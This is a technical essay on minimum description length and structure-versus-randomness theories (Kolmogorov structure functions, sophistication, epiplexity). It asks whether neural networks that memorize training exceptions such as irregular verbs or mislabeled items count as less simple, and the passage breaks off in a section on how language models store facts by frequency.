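# Do memorized training exceptions make a model less simple? Answers from description length

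## Rules, exceptions and code lengths

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something in an agreed code. Statisticians and computer scientists use it to define "simple" exactly. Of two descriptions that do the same job, the one with fewer bits is simpler. The measure is harder to apply when a model stores individual cases alongside a general rule. For example, two models of the English past tense might both add "-ed" to the verb, while the second also lists exceptions such as "went", "bought" and "was". The list makes the second model longer to write down, but an English novel encoded with that model takes fewer bits because errors like "goed" don't have to be corrected. Whether the second model is less simple depends on which of these lengths one counts.

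The same question arises on a much larger scale with neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Large language models, which predict text one small piece (a "token") at a time, have billions of them. Training runs examples through the network, measures its errors with a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Nobody writes rules or lists into the network. Training stores both grammatical patterns and individual facts, such as one person's phone number, in the same weights.

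Larger networks hold more of these individual items, and they also predict better. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained networks of the type behind most language models on random binary sequences, which have no rule to learn. They found that the number of bits a network could store grew roughly in proportion to its parameter count. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 language models on text from July 2026, so recent that the models had probably not trained on it, and the larger ones generally predicted it better. Many researchers think neural networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn solutions with short descriptions among those that fit the data, and they often use it to explain why networks generalize. If every stored item makes a network less simple, larger networks seem to become less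 simple while generalizing better, which would conflict with this explanation. There may be no conflict if stored items make a network less simple only under some codes.

### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of binary digits to each thing to be described. *k* bits can distinguish 2^*k* things, so a seven-digit phone number without a pattern takes log₂(10⁷), or about 23 bits. The codes in this field are nearly always prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example a = 0, b = 10, c = 11. A receiver who gets 0110 can only read it as "aca". If the codeword for c were 01, the code would no longer be a prefix code. The string 010 could then mean "ab" or "ca", and the sender would need a separator between letters.

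Kraft's inequality limits how many short codewords a prefix code can have, whatever the code describes. A prefix code with codeword lengths *L(x)* exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−*L(x)*) over all *x* is at most 1. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so shortening the codeword for b would require lengthening another.

Numbers that are never negative and add up to at most 1 behave like probabilities, and the correspondence runs both ways. Every prefix code implies a probability for each item, and every probability distribution *p* yields a prefix code with lengths

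*L(x)* = −log₂ *p(x)*,

rounded up to a whole number. An event with probability 1/2 costs one bit and an event with probability 1/1024 costs ten. Grünwald drops the rounding, which adds at most one bit to an entire sequence. If the data really do come from the distribution *p*, this code also has the shortest expected length of any.

If about a fifth of the digits in a sequence of 10,000 binary digits are ones, a code based on that frequency needs roughly 0.72 bits per digit, or 7,200 bits in total. A sequence of 10,000 fair coin tosses offers no such saving. Any code chosen before the tosses has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening the sequence by more than 20 bits, because there are too few short codewords for all the possible sequences. After seeing the tosses, anyone can design a code that gives that particular sequence the codeword "1". The sender and receiver therefore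 have to agree on the code before the data arrive, since a code chosen afterwards can make any oddity in the data seem to need almost no extra bits.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

The formula for *L(x)* ties compression to prediction, and arithmetic coding puts it into practice. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities under the model. "A" has probability 0.45 and gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides that stretch according to the model's probabilities for the second letter, and "I" gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. Each letter narrows the interval by a factor equal to its probability. The sender then transmits a binary number that identifies the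 final interval. The number of bits needed is about −log₂ of the interval's width, which is seven in this case. The receiver runs the same model to get the same probabilities and reverses the steps. Letters with high probability under the model barely narrow the interval, so they add almost nothing to the length of the message.

Training a language model minimizes the same quantity. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that occurred, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits per token that an arithmetic coder would use. Summing −log *p* over a whole data set *D* gives the data length, *L(D|H)*, which is the number of bits needed to describe the data once the model *H* is known. Suppose a model that has only the "-ed" rule gives "went" a probability of 1/1024 in some sentence. The word then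 takes ten bits to encode. If training raises the probability to 0.99, it takes only about a hundredth of a bit.

That saving doesn't count the bits needed to store the model's parameters. Tan and colleagues exclude them from their code length, as is common when comparing predictions. But the receiver cannot decode anything without the model, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges that, strictly speaking, the bits for the parameters belong in the count. Including them makes a great difference when the question is what the parameters have stored.

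### Shortest programs and the MDL principle

Counting the model's description length requires a code for models, and the most general choice is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and halts. In the notation of *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), *K(x)* = min{|*p*| : *U(p)* = *x*}, where *U* is a fixed universal computer and |*p*| is the length of program *p*. A sequence made of 2,500 repetitions of 0001 has very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. For a sequence of coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence.

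The definition depends on the language, but for any two general-purpose languages, the complexities of a string differ by at most a constant *C*, which is the same for every string. This is because a program written in one language can run in the other with an interpreter placed in front of it. *C* hardly matters for long strings, but it matters for a single irregular verb, since an interpreter can take thousands of bits and encoding the verb takes perhaps ten. We therefore cannot use Kolmogorov complexity alone to decide, independently of the language, whether one remembered item makes a model more complex. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the shortest program for every input.

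Jorma Rissanen made the idea usable in statistics from 1978 on, with more restricted codes whose lengths one can actually work out. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the model that gives the shortest total code length, meaning all the bits needed to recover the data, including any spent on the model. The earliest version uses a two-part code, which states the hypothesis first and then the data with its help. Its length is

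*L(H)* + *L(D|H)*,

where the first term, the hypothesis length, covers the bits needed to describe the model alone. Grünwald explains the trade-off with curves through points on a graph. A straight line is short to describe but leaves large errors to write out. A polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass exactly through any *n* points and leaves no errors, but its coefficients take many bits. The minimum of the sum usually lies somewhere in between. (Writers on MDL often use "model" for a whole family of distributions, such as all second-degree polynomials, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out. A trained network, with its weights fixed, is a single hypothesis *H*.)

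The data term has one natural definition, −log₂ *P(D|H)*, but the hypothesis term has none, since the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. This difficulty led Rissanen and others to codes without a separate hypothesis part, including prequential codes, which encode each example with a model trained on the earlier ones.

MDL also doesn't assume that the world is simple. Grünwald calls it a strategy of choosing simple hypotheses while data are few. If the true curve is an exponential and the learner has only polynomials, MDL selects polynomials of higher degree as the data accumulate. A learner that follows MDL may well choose longer hypotheses as it sees more data, so a long hypothesis is not in itself a sign that the preference for simplicity has failed.

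### Three meanings of "simple"

People who call a network simple may mean that it has few parameters, that it is a short hypothesis, or that it gives a short total code. A network can be simple in one of these senses but not in another.

A parameter count is the easiest measure to obtain, but it is crude. It amounts to a code that uses the same number of bits for every weight. Grünwald cites an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two psychological laws that relate, say, the intensity of a light to its perceived brightness. Stevens' law has the form *y* = *ax^b* and Fechner's the form *y* = *a* ln(*x* + *b*), with random noise added to each. Both have two free parameters. Yet when the experimenters generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted them better in 67% of the trials, because its curve can bend to suit more patterns. In *A Minimum Description Length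 Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a network that could in principle hold an entire body of text in a single weight, written as one long string of digits. The parameter count also fails to show whether a network has memorized exceptions, since two networks of the same design have the same number of parameters even if one has stored a thousand phone numbers and the other none.

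Storing the phone numbers does lengthen the hypothesis, provided that the number of bits used to encode a weight depends on its value. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes few bits and 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes many, even though it is the smaller number. However, a short hypothesis is not necessarily a general one. With only three training examples, a list of the three answers may take fewer bits than the rule behind them.

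Total code length is the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it, and minimizing it can give a very different result from minimizing the loss alone. In one experiment, Abudy and colleagues evolved small networks to predict strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, starting from a network that already solved the task perfectly. When the search minimized total code length, it ended with a 139-bit network that encoded the training strings in 1,529 bits, for a total of 1,668. When it minimized only the loss, under a cap on network size, it ended with a 430-bit network that encoded them in 1,488 bits, for a total of 1,918. The second network was 291 bits longer but shortened the encoded data by only 41 bits. The extra bits captured accidents of the training sample, and on the test strings the second network's code was 13% longer than the optimum,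 compared with 0.1% for the first.

Recent papers on simplicity bias do not all use the same length. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a learner that returns the shortest predictor among those that agree with every training example. This definition has no data term, so the predictor has to reproduce the exceptions however much longer they make it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead identify the bias with the shortest two-part code. The length of that code includes the hypothesis once and the extra bits from poor predictions on every example, so a more complex hypothesis is preferred once there are enough examples for its better predictions to offset its added length. This learner may leave an exception out of its hypothesis and encode it in the data term. Although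 both papers appeal to MDL, they can therefore give different answers about the same stored item.

### Exceptions and the four test cases

An exception is a training example that the model's learned general rule does not predict, so it needs a long code when encoded using that rule. A stored exception is one that the trained model reproduces because its weights hold information about that example.

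A model that reproduces an example may not have stored it, because the example may be predictable. For example, a model can produce the alphabet in order without having memorized any particular page. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) tries to separate memorized text from predictable text. It classes about 40% of the passages in one benchmark as common, predictable text, although each passage occurs only once in the training data. What counts as an exception also depends on the rule. In the MDL view, noise is whatever remains to be encoded once the model is given, and we can never rule out that another model would find a pattern in it.

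Four test cases differ in what the stored information is good for afterwards.

The first is a random wrong label, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. Nothing in the picture explains the error, and it will recur in later pictures only by chance. Memorizing the label doesn't help a model classify new photographs and may make it misclassify a similar cat.

An arbitrary fact seen once is true but doesn't help predict other data. For example, a phone number on a stranger's lost-dog notice takes about 23 bits to encode, and those bits have no further use if the number never appears again.

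The past tense "went" is arbitrary, since a learner couldn't predict it from "go," but it occurs in almost any story. The model has to store the form only once, and doing so shortens the encoding each time the word appears.

The last case is a member of a rare group whose other members appear later. A learner who forms plurals with "-s" has to treat "criteria" as an oddity at first, but what the learner stored for it helps when "phenomena" and "automata" appear. Model size seems to matter here. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) planted new tasks at controlled frequencies in the training text of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex. In a simplified version of the experiment, small models learned a little of a rare task each time it appeared, then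 lost it while they trained on the common ones.

A learner cannot always tell these cases apart at first. Someone who has seen only regular plurals could mistake "criteria" for a misprint until they encounter other plurals that follow the same pattern.

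## Storing an exception in the model or in the data

A sender who has to transmit the word "criteria" exactly must use bits to encode it, whether it is a misprint or a real plural. In a two-part code, with length *L(H)* + *L(D|H)*, those bits can go in either part. The sender can add the exception to the hypothesis as an extra entry beside the rule, or keep the hypothesis short and correct its mistake in the data part.

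Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, list what the sender and receiver have to agree on beforehand: a set of possible hypotheses, a way of getting predictions from each, and a probability α(*h*) for each hypothesis *h*. For a neural network, the hypotheses are the possible settings of the weights. The sender then picks the *h* that minimizes

−log₂ α(*h*) − log₂ *p*(*Y* | *X*; *h*),

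where *X* stands for the inputs and *Y* for their labels. The first term is the hypothesis length and the second is the data length. The receiver already has the inputs, so only the labels need encoding. Yang and colleagues use the same arrangement and explain that the goal is to learn how labels depend on inputs, so the cost of the inputs themselves doesn't count towards learning.

### Exceptions to a decision tree

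*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) is the classic treatment of exceptions in such a code. A decision tree sorts objects by a series of questions, and each path ends in a "leaf" with a default class. The paper's small example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, with a last column that marks each morning as suitable or unsuitable for an unspecified activity. The receiver has the table without the last column. The sender transmits a tree, then names the mornings in each leaf whose class differs from that leaf's default.

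To name *k* exceptions among *n* objects, the sender first gives the number *k* and then says which of the possible sets of *k* objects it is. This takes

log₂(*b* + 1) + log₂ C(*n*, *k*) bits,

where *b* is the largest value that *k* could have and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* objects out of *n*.

A tree with three questions classifies all 14 mornings correctly and takes 18.170 bits. Although it has no exceptions, the data part still takes 5.585 bits, because the sender has to report a count of zero for each of the five leaves. The total is just under 24 bits. By the same formulas, a tree that asks only about humidity comes to about 19 bits, and a single leaf that calls every morning suitable, with five exceptions, comes to about 16. Quinlan and Rivest conclude that no question is worth its cost on such a small table. The best tree under their code therefore gets five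 of the 14 mornings wrong and leaves them all to the data part. (Sending the column directly would take 14 bits, so even this tree doesn't compress it.)

They also consider a tree that splits on the row number. It has a separate leaf for every morning, so it amounts to a lookup table that stores every label in the model. In their basic tree code it would take about 31 bits, more than twice the length of the label column it reproduces.

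These results depend on how well each part is coded. Quinlan and Rivest warn that a wasteful code for exceptions tends to produce trees that are too large, while a wasteful code for trees produces ones that are too small. They list exceptions leaf by leaf because this suits their search procedure, but a single list for the whole table would cut the data part of the three-question tree from 5.585 bits to 3.

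### Ten errors among a thousand items

In a larger example, we can count the bits for a rule and for its exceptions separately. Suppose a rule takes 100 bits to state and predicts a yes-or-no label for each of 1,000 items, but gets ten wrong. Because there are only two labels, the receiver can correct the errors once he knows which items are wrong. Identifying those items takes log₂ C(1000, 10), or about 78 bits, plus at most ten bits to state how many there are.

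If the sender puts this list in the data part, the hypothesis is 100 bits long and the data part is 78. If the sender puts it in the hypothesis, which then reads "apply the rule, except to these ten items", the hypothesis grows to 178 bits and the data part shrinks to zero. The total is 178 bits either way.

If every item instead appears 20 times, always with the same label, there are 20,000 labels, and the rule gets 200 of them wrong. Flagging those errors takes log₂ C(20000, 200), or about 1,611 bits. A list in the hypothesis still contains only ten items, takes 78 bits, and corrects all 200 errors.

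| Where the exceptions are | Hypothesis length | Data length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items appear once, exceptions in the data | 100 | 78 | 178 |
| Items appear once, exceptions in the model | 178 | 0 | 178 |
| Items appear 20 times, exceptions in the data | 100 | 1,611 | 1,711 |
| Items appear 20 times, exceptions in the model | 178 | 0 | 178 |

(All lengths are in bits and leave out the count of exceptions, which never takes more than 15.)

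So with repeats, the longer hypothesis gives a total about 1,500 bits shorter. Finzi and colleagues note more generally that a two-part code can store a repeating pattern once in the model instead of duplicating it in the code for the data.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that an entry adds *c* bits to the hypothesis, that the item appears *r* times in the data, and that the entry saves *s* bits at each appearance. Storing the item shortens the total code when

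*r* × *s* > *c*.

If the savings vary, or if the entry changes the predictions for other items, one compares the total change in data length over all the examples with *c*. In the example, an entry takes about 7.8 bits on average and flagging an error takes about the same, so storing an exception that appears once leaves the total length about the same, and storing one that appears twice shortens it.

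An entry for an exception can save bits without correcting an outright error. In the earlier example, raising the probability of "went" saved about ten bits per use, so a 25-bit entry would shorten the total description by the third use. Other entries save much less per use. English speakers say "give the library a book" but not "donate the library a book", although "donate" otherwise behaves much like "give". A grammar without this restriction assigns probability to a form that never occurs. If that form gets half the probability, an entry ruling it out saves one bit each time "donate" is used, so a 25-bit entry needs more than 25 uses to shorten the total description. Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, use MDL in this way to estimate how much language a learner needs to hear before they can learn such restrictions.

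A preference for short total codes can therefore keep exceptions in a language indefinitely. In simulations described in *Acquisition and Evolution of Natural Language*, exceptions remained stable over 1,000 generations of learners. Each generation chose the simplest grammar, measured by MDL, for the sentences it heard from the generation before.

However, repetition pays for accidents as readily as it pays for facts. When Abudy and colleagues had their small networks predict strings of correctly matched parentheses, the network that minimized only the loss again spent more bits than it saved, 240 against about 39. If the same training strings had appeared seven times over, those bits would have saved about 270 and the longer network would have had the shorter total. Its code for the test strings was still 15% longer than the optimum. (Training passes are not repeats in this sense. A network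 may see an example in a hundred passes, but the message contains its label only once.)

Quinlan and Rivest did something similar with their trees by counting the whole data set more than once. If a tree takes *t* bits and its exceptions take *d*, counting the data *c* times changes the total from *t* + *d* to about *t* + *cd*. On the Endgame data set, the chosen tree grew from 15 leaves to 35 with the data counted twice and to 71 with the data counted eight times. Its error rate on new examples fell from 17.9% to 11.5%, then rose slightly to 12.0%. On the LED data set, the tree grew from 83 leaves to 95 and the error rate stayed at about 27%. The larger trees recorded finer distinctions, only some of which held for new examples.

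### What the example assumes

The figure of 78 bits depends on a shared list of the 1,000 items, which lets the sender refer to an item by its position in at most ten bits. (Ten items need 78 bits instead of 100 because their order doesn't matter.) A model that has to work outside the list needs another way to recognize its exceptions. Suppose each item is an arbitrary string of 40 binary digits and the model must pick out its ten exceptions from all 2⁴⁰ possible strings. Storing the exceptions in the model then takes about 378 bits. If each item appears once, flagging the errors in the data part still takes 78 bits, 300 fewer, because the receiver has the inputs and the flags can refer to positions. With four appearances per item, flagging takes 319 bits and is still shorter than storing the exceptions in the model. With five it takes 400, so storing them is shorter.

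The sender could shorten the entries by giving only enough digits to tell each exception from the other 999 items. Thirteen digits would usually be enough. But about 134 million possible strings begin with the same 13 digits as any given exception, and the model would reverse the rule's label for all of them. This would cause no errors on the training data but could mislabel new inputs.

The description language also matters, because not every language allows a hypothesis of the form "this rule, except for these items", as the example does. A decision tree can treat one item differently only by adding questions until that item is alone in a leaf. Isolating one item among 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no questions, even if each question halves the group. In Quinlan and Rivest's code, each new question adds three bits plus the bits needed to name its attribute. With 20 attributes to choose from,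 the ten questions take about 69 bits, roughly nine times as many as naming the item in a list. If flagging an error takes about eight bits, the item would have to appear nine times before the longer tree made the total description shorter.

For neural networks, the language is the code for the weights, and no such code is standard. Shaw and colleagues note that one can choose any probability distribution over the weights, and that this choice determines which networks count as simple. Yang and colleagues add that the sender must round the weights to some precision, which also affects the balance between the two parts. A stored phone number may take many more bits in one code than in another.

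The figure of 1,611 bits depends on a third assumption, that the sender flags each error separately, without using the earlier ones. A more efficient data code could list the ten items once and specify that the same errors recur at every later appearance. The data length would then be about 78 bits even with 20 appearances, and moving the list into the hypothesis would save nothing. A code that updates its predictions after each label also avoids using the full number of bits for every repeat.

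The example's assumption is still the natural one for a network whose weights no longer change, because each time it repeats a mistake, encoding the correct label takes the same number of bits. If the rule always gives its prediction a probability of 99%, each label it gets wrong takes 6.6 bits to encode and each label it gets right takes about 0.015. The 20,000 labels then take 1,616 bits in total, almost the same as the list of flags. Language models are a partial exception, since they can pick up a repeated fact from earlier in the same document without changing their weights.

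### Is the boundary arbitrary?

If 78 bits can move from one part of the message to the other without changing the total length, one might object that the boundary between model and data is only a convention. The claim that the exceptions made the model more complex would then mean very little.

This objection has good support. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) credits Turing with observing that the distinction between program and data isn't fundamental, since a universal computer can read another machine's program as part of its own input. In *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans describe two extremes for where the boundary can fall. At one extreme, the "model" is just a universal computer, which takes a fixed number of bits, and everything specific to the data, including the rule, is in its input. At the other, the model is a program that prints exactly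 these data, and its input is empty. Both descriptions can come within a constant of the shortest total length.

Common sense doesn't settle what belongs in the model either. *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (2012) gives the example of a horse with three legs. An optimal two-part description of that horse may well put the missing leg in the model part, although an ideal horse has four, and the paper accepts this as correct when the data concern only that horse. Several theories try to draw the boundary between model and data in a principled way, usually by choosing the smallest model that still allows near-optimal compression. *Two Problems for Sophistication* (Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, 2015) identifies problems in many of these theories and suggests that an objective measure of the structural part may be impossible.

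The total is much less ambiguous, because it is a single number once the parties have fixed a code, and it is fairly stable across codes. Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if its shortest total never exceeds that of any other two-part code by more than a fixed constant, so the shortest totals of any two universal codes differ by at most a constant. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the constant hardly matters when repeated errors add millions of bits, but it may well exceed the 78 bits needed for ten exceptions that each appear once.

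The split between model and data has no comparable guarantee. Bloem and colleagues construct a universal computer that refers to machine number *i* by a row of 2^*i* zeros. On this computer, a model that normally takes 400 bits would need more storage than the observable universe contains. The shortest total description still changes only by a constant, because a program can first call a more efficient universal computer and describe the model to that one.

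With a trained network, the boundary is less arbitrary than in these constructions. Whatever is in the weights belongs to *H*, and the network's predictions determine the data length. He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, use this to define forgetting as the increase in the number of bits needed to encode an old example after the weights change. We can therefore determine whether a network reproduces an exception and how many bits of data length that saves, but we can't determine how many bits the exception adds to the hypothesis until we specify a code for the weights.

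The split also matters when a learner weights the two parts unequally. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) studies learners that multiply the hypothesis length by a factor λ before adding the data length. With λ = 1, putting the ten exceptions in the hypothesis or in the data gives the same score, as before. With λ = 2, leaving them in the data gives a score of 278 and storing them in the hypothesis gives 356. With λ = 1/2, the scores are 128 and 89, so the learner stores them in the hypothesis. As λ approaches zero, the learner fits every training label if it can, however long the hypothesis is.

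Equal weights (λ = 1) give the shortest code but not always the best predictor. Zhu and Srebro prove that with these weights, and a rule available that is wrong on 1% of cases, the learner can in the worst case end up with an error rate of about 5.4%, however much data it sees. Letting λ grow in proportion to the square root of the number of examples removes this problem. Quinlan and Rivest, however, lowered the error on several data sets by counting the data twice, which amounts to λ = 1/2. The two results are compatible because Zhu and Srebro's figure is for the least favorable combination of description language and data, while Quinlan and Rivest suspected that their code was inefficient and had made some trees too small.

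### The four test cases under a two-part code

When a single photograph has a random wrong label, storing that label in the model does not shorten the total description. In the best case, where the model can refer to a shared list of photographs, the entry takes as many bits as the correction it replaces. A network that receives only pixels has no such list and must encode enough of the picture to recognize it, so storing the label will probably lengthen both the hypothesis and the total. If the data set contains 20 copies of the photograph with the same wrong label, storing the label in the model can shorten the total even though the label is false, because the code has to reproduce the data as they are.

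A phone number that appears once takes about 23 bits whether it is stored in the model or in the data. In the data, the digits appear at the point in the text where the receiver needs them. Storing them in the model takes some further bits to specify whose number it is or when to produce it. Moving the number into the model therefore makes the model longer and, at best, leaves the total description length the same.

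The word "went", however, recurs, so in any sizable English text, storing it as an exception saves more bits in the data than the entry adds to the model. The model with the exception is therefore better under MDL, even though its hypothesis is longer.

Whether a rule for a rare group shortens the description depends on how many of the group's members are in the data. Suppose that a separate entry for an irregular plural takes 30 bits, a rule turning "-on" into "-a" takes 40, and marking a noun as one that follows the rule takes 10. With "criteria" alone, the separate entry is shorter, at 30 bits against 50. Adding "phenomena" makes the two methods tie at 60, and adding "automata" makes the rule shorter, at 70 against 90. A sender who has all three words before choosing the hypothesis will include the rule, provided that the words occur often enough for it to save more bits than it takes.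 If the data end at "criteria", the two-part code doesn't count the bits that the rule would save on later plurals.

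## Where theories of structure and randomness place exceptions

Theories of structure use the description with the smallest model among those whose total length is close to the shortest possible. The model in that description counts as structure, and the data part counts as randomness. An exception is part of the structure only if leaving it out of the model would make the total description longer.

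### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 Andrey Kolmogorov proposed comparing models of every size. In his version, a model of a data string *X* is a finite set *S* of strings that includes *X*. If *X* has 10,000 binary digits and 2,000 of them are ones, *S* might be the set of all strings with that many digits and that many ones. A receiver who knows the set needs log₂|*S*| more bits to pick out *X*, which is about 7,200 in this example. The structure function gives the smallest number of such bits that any model of at most *a* bits allows:

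*h_X(a)* = min { log₂|*S*| : *X* ∈ *S*, *K(S)* ≤ *a* },

where *K(S)* is the length of the shortest program that lists the set. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, use a nearly equivalent version in which the model is a probability distribution *P* and the data part takes −log₂ *P(X)* bits. A trained network is a model of this kind, so *h_X(a)* is the lowest loss, summed over the training data, that any network of at most *a* bits could reach.

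On a graph with model size along the bottom, the curve *h_X(a)* starts at the full length of *X*, where there is no model, and ends at zero, where the model contains all of *X*. Wan (2025), in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws from the Perspective of Conditional Kolmogorov*, calls this last case memorization because the model is a copy of the data. The sum *a* + *h_X(a)* can't fall below the Kolmogorov complexity *K(X)* by more than a constant. This limit is a straight line on the graph that drops one bit for every bit added to the model. The curve begins above the line, because very small models miss regularities in the data, and eventually meets it. The smallest model where they meet is the minimal sufficient statistic. Together, the bits added to the model up to that point shorten the rest of the description by more than their own length. Beyond it, each added bit shortens the rest by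 only one bit, so the total stays the same.

The savings needn't come steadily. Pan and colleagues describe a string in three parts, the first alternating between 0 and 1, the second with an extra 1 at every prime position, and the third random. The curve drops as soon as the model has enough bits to describe the alternation. It then stays level until the model has room for a program that generates prime numbers, where it drops again and meets the line. After that, a larger model can only memorize the random part almost bit by bit. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, is among the papers that study which shapes are possible. According to Pan and colleagues' summary of this work, almost any descending curve that stays above the line belongs to some string.

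In the earlier example of a 100-bit rule with ten exceptions among 1,000 items, the curve depends on how often each item appears. If each item appears once, the curve already meets the line at 100 bits, because storing the exceptions takes as many bits as it saves. The minimal sufficient statistic therefore contains only the rule. If each item appears 20 times, each of the 78 bits used to store the exceptions saves about 20 bits, so the minimal sufficient statistic has 178 bits and includes the exceptions.

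The second result again assumes that the model predicts each label separately. Kolmogorov's definition also allows, as a model, the set of all label sequences in which some ten items break the rule every time they appear. That set takes only a few bits more to describe than the rule, and it leaves the list of ten items in the data part. In Kolmogorov's unrestricted theory, the repetition of the exceptions therefore counts as structure, but which items they are still counts as randomness. A network with fixed weights can keep the list only in its weights.

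Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel defined in 1988, draws the same kind of boundary but uses programs instead of sets. The sophistication of a string *x* is the length of the shortest total program *p* that produces *x* from some input *d*, with |*p*| + |*d*| within *c* bits of *K(x)*. A total program is one that halts on every input. This requirement rules out the extreme case from the previous section, in which the "model" is only an interpreter for other programs, because an interpreter never halts when the program it is running doesn't.

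Finzi and colleagues raise two difficulties in applying sophistication to trained networks. First, strings with high sophistication exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string is one of them. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that a given proof system can't establish that any specific string has a complexity above some limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models contain terabytes of information. Second, the definition puts no limit on computing time, so a string that looks irregular to any real learner may have a short program that would take longer than the age of the universe to find or run.

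### Epiplexity and the limited observer

Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity for an observer with limited computing time. Let *X* be a random variable whose values are whole data sets of *n* bits, and let 𝒫_*T* be the programs that can generate such a data set, and compute the probability of any given one, within *T(n)* steps. The best program is

P* = argmin over P in 𝒫_*T* of { |P| + E[log₂ 1/*P(X)*] },

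where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the data sets that the source might produce. The two parts of the minimum are

*S_T(X)* = |P*| and *H_T(X)* = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(X)*].

*S_T* is the epiplexity, or structure, and *H_T* is the time-bounded entropy, or randomness. If two programs tie, the definition uses the shorter one. For labels, Finzi and colleagues define the same quantities given the inputs.

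Uniform random data have almost no epiplexity. If *X* is a sequence of *n* fair coin tosses, a program of some small fixed length *c* can give every sequence the probability 2^(−*n*), so *S_T* + *H_T* is at most *n* + *c*. No program can encode the tosses in fewer than *n* bits on average, so *H_T* is at least *n*. This leaves at most *c* bits for *S_T*, however long the sequence is.

The same is true of data that only look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of *k* bits into *n* bits that no fast test can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output a million, an observer with unlimited time could try every seed and find only 256 bits of randomness. For observers limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that *H_T* exceeds *n* − 2 − *n*ε(*k*) and that *S_T* is at most *c* + *n*ε(*k*), where ε(*k*) is the negligible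 advantage that a fast test can gain. If a fast model could assign the generator's outputs noticeably higher probabilities than coin tosses have, checking those probabilities would be a fast way to distinguish the outputs from coin tosses. So a list of passwords from such a generator is a list of arbitrary facts for a polynomial-time observer, even though a short program produced it.

Their experiments with cellular automata, which update a row of black and white cells by a simple fixed rule, show a similar effect in real networks. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. With one rule the models learned the task quickly, with another their loss never improved, and with a third it kept falling slowly. All three rules are equally short to write down, but only the third produced data with high epiplexity.

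Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*. They acknowledge that this guaranteed growth in structure is very modest, and well below what they estimate for natural data.

### One data set or all possible data sets

Epiplexity is defined for a source of data, while Kolmogorov's and Koppel's measures are defined for a single string. Finzi and colleagues explain that simply adding a time limit to Koppel's definition doesn't work. An interpreter that stops every program after a fixed number of steps always halts, so it counts as total. It could then serve as the short "model" for any string, with all the content in its input, and every string would have almost the same low sophistication.

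Averaging over possible data sets also changes the treatment of exceptions. Suppose a careless worker labels the 1,000 items and gets each one wrong with a probability of 1%, so that a second data set would contain different errors. With a program that contains the 100-bit rule and an error rate of 1%, the data takes about 81 more bits to encode on average, for a total of 181. Another program also lists the ten errors from one data set and gives each of those wrong labels a probability of 99%. This program is 78 bits longer, and the data takes about 65 more bits on average because most other data sets have the correct labels for those items, so the expected total is 324 bits. Storing the ten errors made no difference to the total for a single data set, but it adds about 143 bits when the total is averaged over all possible data sets.

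The break-even condition from the previous section, *r* × *s* > *c*, still holds if *r* is the expected number of appearances instead of the actual number. If a phone number appears in only one of every hundred possible data sets, storing it takes at least 23 bits and saves an average of 0.23. Finzi and colleagues similarly describe configuration files full of randomly generated access keys as data with almost nothing to learn.

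The result therefore depends on the assumed source of the labels. If the worker copied them from a misprinted catalog, every data set would contain the same ten errors. If each item appeared once, storing the errors would take as many bits as it saved, and the rule about ties would still leave them out. If each item appeared a few times, storing them would save bits overall for a program that predicts each label separately. Someone with only one data set can't always tell which of these sources produced it.

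### Facts in order of frequency

Pan and colleagues use the structure function to explain which facts language models store as the models grow. In their Syntax-Knowledge model, a simplified source of text, each sentence combines a fact with a way of expressing it. For example, "Alice was born on January 1, 2000" and "Alice entered the world on January 1, 2000" express the same fact with different syntax. As the text gets longer, new facts keep appearing, but the number of parameters in the syntax stays fixed.

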